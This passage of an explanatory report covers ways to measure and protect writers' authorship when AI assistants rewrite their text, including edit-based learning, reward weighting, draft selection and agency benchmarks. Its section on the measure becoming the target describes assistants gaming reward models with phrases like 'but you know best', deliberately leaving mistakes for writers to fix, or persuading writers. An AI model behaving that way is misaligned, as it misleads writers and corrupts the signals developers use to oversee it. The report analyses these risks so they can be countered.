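Each text needs several readers. If readers' guesses about a paragraph had a standard deviation of 20 points (an invented figure), the average of ten guesses would have a standard error of about 6 points (20/√10 ≈ 6.3). A developer could then spot a paragraph that makes a writer who put herself at 60 seem to be at 80, but could detect a shift of four or five points only by averaging across many writers.

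Readers can also guess a writer's support correctly from a paragraph full of reasons she doesn't hold. Someone can use the list of points to check whether each one survived in the paragraph. This doesn't require ten readers, and a language model might do much of it, although developers would need to verify its judgements.

### An algorithm that learns from edits

Edits take no extra effort to report, because people make them for their own purposes. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, developed a way to train on them. Each record consists of a request, the assistant's draft and the version the user ended up with. The procedure they tested works as follows:

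1. Count the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the draft into the final version, and divide by the draft's length. This is the edit cost, and it is 0 for an unedited draft.
2. Train one copy of the assistant to imitate the final versions.
3. Train a second copy on preference comparisons in which the final version beats the draft.
4. Train a third copy on both objectives together.
5. In use, pick one copy to answer each new request, observe the edit cost and update that copy's average.

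After trying each copy once, the system picks the one with the lowest value of

average edit cost − α√(log t / n)

where t is the number of the current request, n is how often that copy has answered, and α controls how readily the system experiments. Suppose that t is 50 and α is 0.3. A copy that has answered 30 times with an average cost of 0.40 gets a value of 0.29. One that has answered only five times, with an average of 0.50, gets 0.23 and answers next, because five answers are too few to rule it out.

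Misra and colleagues tested this with a language model playing a user with a hidden list of preferences. When the training edits corrected everything the simulated user disliked, the average edit cost fell from 0.95 to 0.28 for summaries and from 0.51 to 0.42 for emails. The copy trained only on comparisons did better on emails (0.34) but worse than the original assistant on summaries (1.08), which is why the method chooses between copies. When the training edits corrected only some of the faults, imitating the final versions barely helped with summaries (0.93), because those versions still contained the other faults.

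The method treats the ideal assistant as one whose drafts people edit least, subject to a limit on how far it departs from the original model. The resident didn't edit her paragraph, so it would have a cost of 0 and become an example to imitate. The simulated users could not make her mistake in the same way, because their instructions stated what they wanted each time they edited.

A correction may also apply to only one letter. In *Learning What to Keep*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to split feedback into separate rules and predict which ones should apply to future requests. A preference for short sentences probably should, but a correction to a name or a date should not. Across five kinds of writing, again with simulated feedback, the method beat the best alternative by an average of 1.1 to 1.6 points, depending on the model. This matters for authorship because an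 assistant that concluded from the resident's correction that she likes six-month trials might propose one in her next letter, on an unrelated subject.

### Why edits are ambiguous

An edit cost of 0 can mean that the user was satisfied, was in a hurry or didn't notice a change, and the interface can encourage users to hurry. Tao and colleagues point out that commercial assistants typically list many revisions, followed by a single prompt to apply them all. Accepting everything takes one click, which is quicker than deciding on each revision. In a study they cite, 35% of 156 students in Pakistan said they accepted AI suggestions for academic writing without evaluating them critically.

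People also edit smooth prose less. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) found that people made substantially fewer edits to AI-generated scientific abstracts than to human-written ones, mainly because of properties of the text such as readability. But people with doctorates edited the AI abstracts more. A low number of edits may therefore reflect the editor's experience as well as the draft.

People may edit a sentence without checking it. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), people revised AI-written descriptions of videos. One draft mentioned "golden fritters with chili sauce", and a participant rewrote the sentence and changed the sauce to ketchup. The video showed a red sauce, but nothing on the screen or soundtrack identified it. An edit count would register this as a correction, although the participant had replaced one unsupported detail with another.

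People also edit for reasons that have little to do with authorship. When Baumler and colleagues asked participants to personalise AI drafts, the participants reported correcting facts in about 31% of them. One person replaced "Zoom" with "WhatsApp video call", which made the text accurate. Another changed "assistance" to "help", which made the text sound more like its writer. The study asked participants what kinds of edits they had made, and an assistant could occasionally do the same by offering a one-tap choice between "fact", "wording" and "opinion".

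Reversions are easier to interpret. If the resident changes "should introduce the lane now" back to "should try the lane for six months", she has rejected a specific change to her view. A record of only the first AI draft and the final text would not show any reversal in between, so software would need to save the intermediate versions. A discarded draft is harder to interpret because she may have disliked it, borrowed its best argument for her own letter, or decided not to write to the paper after all.

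### Follow-ups and pay

To catch losses like the resident's, a developer can ask the writer for the two ratings again a few days after she sends a text, and ask whether anyone misunderstood her. BITE, the browser extension described earlier, shows that software can prompt people for a second rating, but its eight users wrote very little with it. compar:IA could not easily run such a survey, because visitors don't need an account and the service doesn't collect email addresses.

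The pay people will give up for AI help can show how much they value it overall. In *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing*, Li and colleagues offered each participant a choice between writing an essay or story alone for $3 and writing it with ChatGPT for a randomly chosen amount between $1.50 and $4.50. Participants then had to do the job they chose. From these choices, the researchers estimated that half would take the AI job at $2.15 if ChatGPT wrote the first draft, so its help was worth $0.85 to the typical participant. Help with editing alone was worth $0.10.

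The value can also be negative. For people who were confident in their creative writing, editing help with a story was worth −$0.36, so they would have needed extra pay to accept it. A loss of agency could produce this result. But the estimate comes from a small subgroup, probably about 45 people, and they may instead have expected the edits to waste their time.

These payments reflect the overall value of the help, including the time it saves, not just the loss of authorship. People valued drafting help more than editing help, even though those who chose drafting help were less willing than those who wrote alone to take responsibility if readers criticised the text for misinformation. Participants chose a job before writing anything, so the payments couldn't include a loss they discovered later.

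A researcher could isolate the loss of authorship by offering a writer two assistants that save the same amount of time and write equally well, but differ in how much of her wording and meaning they keep. How much she would give up to get the more faithful one would show how much she values that difference. This would cover only the differences she expected. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

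### A worked protocol

Suppose that 1,000 people each state their position on a proposal, write a paragraph and receive an AI version of it. They rate both texts from 0 to 10 on "says what I think" and then choose between them. The numbers in this example are invented, but the share of votes for AI is close to what Röttger and colleagues found.

The AI text wins 630 of the 1,000 comparisons. In 190 of those wins (30%), the writer scored the AI text lower than her own draft on "says what I think", a conflict that the vote alone does not show.

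These votes aren't necessarily mistakes, because a writer who gives her own draft a 9 and the AI version an 8 may gladly accept the lower score in return for better prose.

Some of the 190 conflicts will be noise, because a writer who sees no real difference may still give the AI text a slightly lower score. If 70 of them involve a one-point gap, counting only larger gaps leaves 120, or 19% of AI wins. Developers should choose the minimum gap in advance, after checking how much scores vary when the same people rate the same texts twice.

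Now suppose that the developer doesn't ask for ratings on the day and emails the 630 writers a week later instead. Assume that nobody has changed her mind, so a complete set of replies would again show 190 conflicts. The result depends heavily on who replies:

| Reply rate with a conflict | Reply rate without one | Replies with a conflict | Replies without one | Apparent share of conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
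| 20% | 20% | 38 | 88 | 30% |
| 50% | 20% | 95 | 88 | 52% |
| 10% | 20% | 19 | 88 | 18% |

People with a complaint may be more likely to reply, or they may be less likely to because they have stopped using the assistant and ignore its emails. In the middle row, 183 people reply and 447 don't. If the developer assumes nothing about those 447, the true share of people with a conflict could be from 15% (if none of the 447 has one) to 86% (if all of them do).

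Ratings from the day would help, because the developer could see whether people who had reported a conflict were more likely to reply, and weight the replies accordingly. But a writer who was happy on the day may be especially likely to reply if her letter later caused an argument, and weighting by first ratings wouldn't correct for this. A better check is to randomly choose 60 of the people who didn't reply and pay them enough that nearly all of them do.

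The resident would be among the other 440 writers who chose the AI text, since she thought it said what she meant. To find out how common her situation is, the developer could show readers both texts from a random sample of these writers and compare the readers' guesses with the positions the writers stated at the start. The average error is more informative than the share of cases in which the AI text produces the worse guess, which would be misleading because it would be about half even if both texts were equally accurate. If guesses miss by 12 points on average with the writers' own drafts and by 17 with the AI versions, the AI versions represent the writers' opinions less accurately.

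### Matching the design to the loss

Developers have to ask the writer about psychological ownership and sense of agency, because an edit log can show how much of the text she typed or changed but not whether she felt in control. To assess voice, they could also ask for the judgement of a friend or relative who doesn't know how she wrote the text. Her rating can reflect a misstatement of her view only if she notices it. To detect misstatements she misses, developers need a record of what she thought beforehand, outside readers or, preferably, both.

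### Burden, privacy and leading questions

Few people would want to fill in a questionnaire about a parking complaint. Tao and colleagues mention instructors in Australia who ask students to justify each decision about an AI output in 50 to 75 words, which may suit a course but not an everyday assistant. A large service could instead survey a tiny fraction of its users and pay them for their time. About 900 complete answers from a random sample would be enough to estimate a share of 30% to within three percentage points, though training a reward model to predict the answers would probably take many more.

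A demanding form could also distort the answers. Joshi and Vogel found that people felt more ownership of a story after they had to hold down a button or move a slider to get it. Spending ten minutes answering questions about a letter might similarly make the writer feel more ownership of it.

Privacy is harder to protect, because people often care most about authorship in the texts they least want strangers to read. Termignon and colleagues report that compar:IA, which publishes its data, removes any conversation in which a filter detects personal data, about 5% of the total. They also think people hold back work-related and confidential requests. An open dataset like this will probably contain few real apologies or break-up messages.

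Edit logs can reveal more than the finished letter because they include text the writer decided not to send, such as an angry sentence. An assistant could calculate the edit cost on the writer's own device and report only the number, but the developer then couldn't tell whether the writer had changed an opinion or a greeting. The writer has to agree before outside readers can see the text, and writers who agree may not be typical.

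The wording of a question can suggest a loss, as in "Does this still feel like yours?" By contrast, "How well does each text say what you think?" applies equally to the writer's draft and the AI version, without suggesting which should score higher.

Even a neutral question may change the vote that follows. Developers can measure this effect by leaving the question out for a random half of writers. If the AI text won 63% of votes without the question and 55% with it, the developer would know that the question lowered the AI's share, but not whether it helped writers notice a real loss or created the kind of dissatisfaction discussed earlier.

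## What happens when a model is optimised to protect authorship?

Suppose a developer has collected writers' answers to a feedback form and trained a model to predict them. The developer can then subtract the predicted loss from the usual reward. If r(x, A) is the predicted preference for text A in reply to request x, and a(x, A) is the predicted authorship cost, the combined reward is

R(x, A) = r(x, A) − λ · a(x, A)

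A developer can train the assistant on R or use R to choose among finished drafts. Röttger and colleagues tested a similar system, which halved the exaggeration of writers' political views, but writers then chose the AI text less often.

### What λ decides

The number λ sets how much more preferred a text must be to offset a greater loss of authorship. Suppose writers report their loss on a scale from 0 to 10 and λ is 0.1. If the loss for one text is five points greater than for another, its predicted preference score must be 0.5 higher to make up for it, which means that raters would choose it over the other 62% of the time.

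The invented numbers for the bus-lane paragraph show what happens as λ rises. If raters ignore authorship altogether, the combined rewards are:

| λ | Polished draft | Light edit | Her own text | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 0.80 | Polished draft |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.05 | 0.80 | Polished draft |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.80 | Light edit |
| 1.5 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.80 | Her own text |

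The light edit serves the resident best, but it scores highest only when λ is between 2/3 and 4/3. The assistant overstates her case when λ is lower and returns her text unchanged when λ is higher.

The right value of λ also depends on how much of the loss raters already count. If they count a share w, the predicted preference is q − w·a, and the combined reward is q − (w + λ)·a. This matches the value to the writer only when λ = 1 − w. If raters count half the loss and the developer sets λ to 1, the combined reward subtracts one and a half times the loss, and the assistant returns the resident's own text. A developer who starts collecting ratings from writers instead of outsiders may therefore need to lower λ.

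By default, the developer sets λ, perhaps based on what writers will pay for a more faithful assistant. The developer could instead let each writer choose, with a control that runs from "polish freely" to "keep my words". A single setting would suit few people, since the tenant who needs a formal notice wants λ near zero and someone writing a wedding speech probably wants it higher. But a control helps only writers who know they have something to protect, and the resident would have had no reason to use it.

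### Choosing the draft that exaggerates least

Röttger and colleagues had found that warnings about exaggeration didn't reliably change writers' choices. In their third study, from December 2025 to January 2026, they tried to change the AI's text instead. They recruited 769 new writers, who followed the earlier procedure for three political propositions each. The AI always worked from bullet points, because the exaggeration had been greatest with them. Each writer received three paragraphs in random order: one from the ordinary system, one from a system with an extra instruction and one from a system that chose among several drafts. Then 2,543 readers rated the paragraphs, with about five readers for each.

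The extra 113-word instruction told the model that AI assistance makes writers seem more extreme and that most writers dislike this, and asked it not to distort the writer's position. Writers seemed 7.4 points more extreme with the ordinary system than in their own paragraphs, and 6.2 points more extreme with the instruction added (p = .08). The instruction may have helped slightly, but most of the exaggeration remained.

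The third system used two reward models, both trained on readers' ratings from the main study:

1. One model read the writer's bullet points and predicted where readers would place her, from 0 to 100, if they saw the paragraph she had written herself.
2. The assistant wrote ten candidate paragraphs.
3. The other model predicted where readers would place her after reading each candidate.
4. The system measured how far each prediction was from the neutral midpoint of 50, and chose the candidate whose distance was closest to that of the writer's own text.

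The system multiplied a gap by 0.688 if the candidate made the writer seem more extreme and by 0.448 if it made her seem more moderate. These weights were the shares of writers who had objected to each kind of change. Suppose the first model predicts that readers will place the resident at 62, which is 12 points from the midpoint. A candidate at 66 is four points too extreme and gets a penalty of 2.75. A candidate at 57 is five points too moderate but gets a penalty of 2.24, so the system picks it. Basing the weights on writers' objections is reasonable, but they reflect how many people objected, not how strongly.

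This selection reduced the exaggeration from 7.4 to 3.4 points. It worked on average even though the reward models missed readers' average judgement on new texts by about 6 and 9 points. Röttger and colleagues also found that larger base models and more training data improved the predictions.

The method protects a narrow part of authorship. It compares distances from the midpoint, so a paragraph that put the resident at 38 would get no penalty, although it would place her on the other side of the argument. This is presumably rare when the model is given her reasons. The method also targets the impression her own paragraph would give, not her actual opinion. If she supports the lane at 60 but writes so vaguely that readers guess 52, the system will aim for 52. The method also ignores her reasons and her voice.

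### Why writers liked the result less

Writers strictly preferred the ordinary AI paragraph to their own in 58.9% of cases, but the selected one in only 48.8%. Selection also weakened several effects of AI that writers generally welcome. The gain in apparent confidence shrank by 27.3%, the gain in clarity by 26.9% and the gain in apparent knowledge by 16.7%.

Röttger and colleagues trace this to how readers form impressions. Readers who find a writer extreme also tend to find her confident and clear and, to a lesser extent, knowledgeable. The more closely an attribute was correlated with extremity, the more selection weakened the AI's effect on it (r = 0.72). In the bus-lane paragraph, for example, "The council should introduce the lane now" is more extreme than the resident's view, but it is also more confident and easier to follow than a sentence about a six-month trial and some worries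 about shops. A system that restores the trial might therefore also make the resident sound more hesitant.

This probably explains much of the fall in preference, but the drafts themselves may also have been worse. To get ten candidates, the system prompted the model for five paragraphs at a time, and a model may write less well that way than when it writes one. The experiment had no group of writers who received one of the ten drafts at random, so it can't separate the effect of selecting a draft from the effect of writing in batches.

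Part of the lost preference may have been a real loss to writers, who care about clarity and got less of it from the selected paragraphs. They still kept most of the gain in clarity. If the ordinary AI text was 9.5 points clearer than the writer's own, as in the main study, the selected text would still have been about 7 points clearer.

But preference would also fall if selection had made writers better off. In the invented example, if the resident ignores authorship when she chooses, she picks the polished draft over her own text 77% of the time and the light edit 60% of the time. Moving her from the polished draft to the light edit therefore lowers preference for the assistant's text by 17 percentage points, although the value to her rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If ratings overvalue exaggerated text, any successful correction will look like a decline in quality.

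The same fall could also mean she is worse off. A duller paragraph with a quality of 1.2 and the same 1.5 loss of authorship would also win 60% of the time, but its net value to her would be −0.3. The share of writers who prefer the AI text doesn't distinguish these cases. Researchers could do so by showing writers where readers had placed them after each paragraph, then asking them to choose. If the selected paragraphs became more popular than the ordinary ones, writers had been overlooking the exaggeration. If they remained less popular, writers were knowingly accepting it in return for better prose.

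### What this means for developers

Röttger and colleagues conclude that developers will have little incentive to train less distorting assistants unless future work resolves the trade-off. A company that compared the two systems by users' immediate approval would reject the more faithful one. Using the more faithful system would also mean paying for ten drafts to deliver one, unless the company trained the assistant to write more faithful paragraphs directly.

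The fall of ten percentage points is probably larger than necessary. The system selected drafts only by their predicted distortion, not by how much writers would like them, which amounts to giving λ a very large value. Among ten drafts, two or three may represent the writer about equally well, and a system that used the combined reward could pick the one she would like most. Röttger and colleagues did not test this.

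How much faithfulness lowers approval also depends on when the company asks for ratings. In the simulated shop described earlier, the better chatbot earned higher ratings only after people learned what they had bought. A developer that measured approval after a letter's readers had replied might find that faithfulness lowers it less than earlier ratings suggest, or even raises it. But later ratings can reflect only the losses people discover, and many misstatements are never discovered.

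### Training an assistant to stop

Another approach avoids ratings altogether. Ellis, Myers and colleagues trained coding assistants to increase the user's empowerment, meaning the influence that her actions have on what happens next. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) defines it as

I(h; F | t)

where t is the text so far, h is the next word the person writes, F is the later text, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing h helps to predict F. A person's next word can't tell anyone much about the future if they could already guess the word. The assistant should therefore write the predictable parts and leave the rest to her.

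The method, called Empower, cuts an existing program at a random point. A language model estimates how probable the real continuation is, and the assistant trains on the longest stretch from the cut whose combined probability stays above a threshold. In the experiment with people, the threshold was about 6%. If the next four words have probabilities of 90%, 80%, 90% and 5%, the combined probability is 65% after three words and 3% after four, so the assistant learns to write three words and stop.

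Eighteen people then worked on a programming problem, first alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One used Empower, and the other was the same model without this training, limited to short suggestions. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which was which. Ellis and colleagues found the following:

| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Would enjoy using it more | 14 people | 4 people |
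| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Here people preferred the assistant that left more to them, so protecting a user's control doesn't always lower approval. The evidence is modest, though. The reported p value for the preference, .015, is from a one-sided test, which counts only results that favour Empower, and the usual two-sided test gives about .03. People may also have made fewer deletions only because Empower's suggestions were half as long.

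Programmers also have an advantage over writers, because they see the harm from losing control before they rate the assistant. When an assistant builds the wrong function without checking first, tests fail and the programmer has to repair the code within minutes. The resident had no tests to run on her paragraph.

Ellis and colleagues expect the method to help with writing too, but they tested it only on competitive programming problems. The method would probably protect some parts of authorship better than others. An assistant that stopped before an unpredictable claim would leave the resident to write the part about the six-month trial. But predictable phrases are ones any writer might use, so an assistant that supplied them all could leave her with a text that states her view in generic language. It could also write "will" where she meant "may", since either word is likely enough to pass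 a threshold of 6%.

To protect voice, a developer could instead reward similarity to the writer's earlier texts. An authorship embedding, like the one used to compare edited wedding vows with people's unaided writing, could score this similarity without asking the writer anything. But that embedding's scores agreed only weakly with writers' own judgements, and an assistant might raise its score by copying a writer's punctuation while changing how she makes a point. The best evidence for personalisation so far comes from the experiment with the AI writing coach, which used prompting rather than training.

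### Benchmarks of support for agency

Developers also need a way to check whether training has worked. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested 25 assistants on six behaviours that they consider supportive of human agency, which they define as the capacity to shape one's future willingly through action. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 simulated messages and filtered them down to 500 for each behaviour from an equally large pool of its own. Another OpenAI model, o3, graded the answers by deducting points from a maximum of ten. The average scores were:

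| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | What scores well | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | Asking for it | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of money | Accepting the value | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement in a dense paragraph | Correcting it unasked | 39.6% |
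| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | Leaving the decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | Helping without giving it away | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | Declining and explaining the limits | 33.0% |

The first and fourth behaviours matter most for a writing assistant, which could ask a user what she thinks before drafting anything. The newest models at the time, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, scored between 62% and 81% on clarifying questions, while 12 older ones scored below 10%. General progress in AI evidently doesn't improve every kind of support for agency, because other behaviours got worse. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on social boundaries, but their Claude 4 successors scored between 12% and 24%.

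A model can also do well on one behaviour and badly on another. Anthropic's models did best overall and were the most likely to leave important decisions to the user, at 59.5% against 26.1% for OpenAI's and 17.8% for xAI's. But they were the worst at accepting a user's unusual values, at 25.1%. A single agency score would hide this difference. An assistant that steers people towards sensible choices may be wrong for a writer with an eccentric opinion, even if it is careful not to make decisions for her.

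People also disagree about what supports agency. When 468 crowd workers graded 900 of the answers, an individual's grades agreed only loosely with the average of the others' (α = .32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The o3 model's grades agreed more closely with the workers' average (α = .58). Sturgeon and colleagues treat neither set of grades as the truth, and note that an experienced user may prefer to get an immediate answer rather than be asked what she meant.

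None of the six behaviours covers ownership, voice or whether a rewrite preserves the writer's opinion. An assistant could score 100% on all of them and still drop the resident's six-month trial. These models are also more than a year old, so their scores are weak evidence about the models people use now.

### When the measure becomes the target

Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to optimise for scores on their tests. The tests end after a single answer, so an assistant could learn to ask about the most important missing detail and then ignore the reply. Sharma and colleagues would like reward models to include empowerment explicitly, but they found a similar problem in their own grader. A phrase such as "but you know best" could sway it.

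Suppose an assistant attaches the note "Change anything that doesn't sound like you" to the resident's polished draft. The note doesn't make the text any more hers, but the model that predicts authorship cost might treat it as a sign of control and lower its prediction from 1.5 to 0.7. Suppose also that raters find the note slightly annoying, which lowers predicted preference by 0.05. With λ at 1, the polished draft with its note now scores 2.0 − 0.05 − 0.7 = 1.25 and the light edit scores 0.9, so training would favour the draft that misstates her view.

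In general, such a note increases the reward whenever λ times the fall in predicted cost exceeds the fall in predicted preference. In this example, any λ above about 0.06 is enough. Raising λ to protect writers also raises the reward for pretending to protect them, and a phrase is usually easier to produce than a faithful paragraph. This can happen without the assistant intending it, because training makes whatever earns a high reward more common.

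Replacing the automatic grader with the writer's own ratings doesn't remove the problem. People felt more ownership of a story after moving a pointless slider, so an assistant might learn to leave a few obvious mistakes for the writer to fix. Fixing them would make her feel more involved without changing the claim about the bus lane. An assistant could also raise the rating for "says what I think" by persuading her, as the slanted assistants did.

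Developers can make such tricks less effective by grading only the text she will send, without the assistant's remarks. They can also add phrases like "but you know best" to finished answers and check that the grades don't change. A stricter test would vary what the writer wants. If the developer gives the assistant two drafts, one in favour of a six-month trial and one in favour of a permanent lane, the results should differ accordingly. Adding a polite note wouldn't help the assistant pass this test. The test is close to the idea behind empowerment because it measures whether the outcome depends on the person.

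An assistant could still pass that test by making both positions more extreme, and so easier to tell apart. The developer would also need to check that readers place each writer where she placed herself.

### What developers say they aim for

OpenAI and Anthropic both now state goals related to authorship. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) announced a revision of the company's public description of how its models should behave. Human agency is one of the revised document's five core values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and that the revision adds default behaviours that support it.

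The new text also deals with the conflict between immediate and considered preferences. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage in which OpenAI criticises two kinds of model. One optimises for immediate approval, which in the combined reward means a λ of zero. The other privately decides what a person "really" wants, which fairly describes a model whose user never agreed to its high λ. OpenAI wants its models to raise considerations that the user may have missed and leave the decision to her. Its example is that "on reflection a user might regret sending an angry email". An assistant following this guidance could have told the resident that the new paragraph had dropped her six-month trial, and asked whether she minded.

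Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 uses a similar standard, under which reliance on its models is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. By that standard, the tenant can freely let a model write her formal notice. The standard is harder to apply to someone who is happy with her letter only because she hasn't noticed what it says.

Neither company's wording specifies how much approval a model should give up to protect a writer's agency. A rewrite that its author likes but readers misunderstand is a difficult case, and Mowshowitz also complains that many of the Model Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

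These documents are statements of intent. OpenAI said its current models don't yet fully reflect the revised text and that it is exploring new training methods to change this, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters.

The measurements described so far can't show whether either document has helped. Sturgeon and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier, and Sharma and colleagues' conversations end in December 2025, so both predate the two documents. The Stanford analysis used Claude conversations from April and May 2026, after Anthropic's constitution, but it has no matching figures from before January to compare them with.
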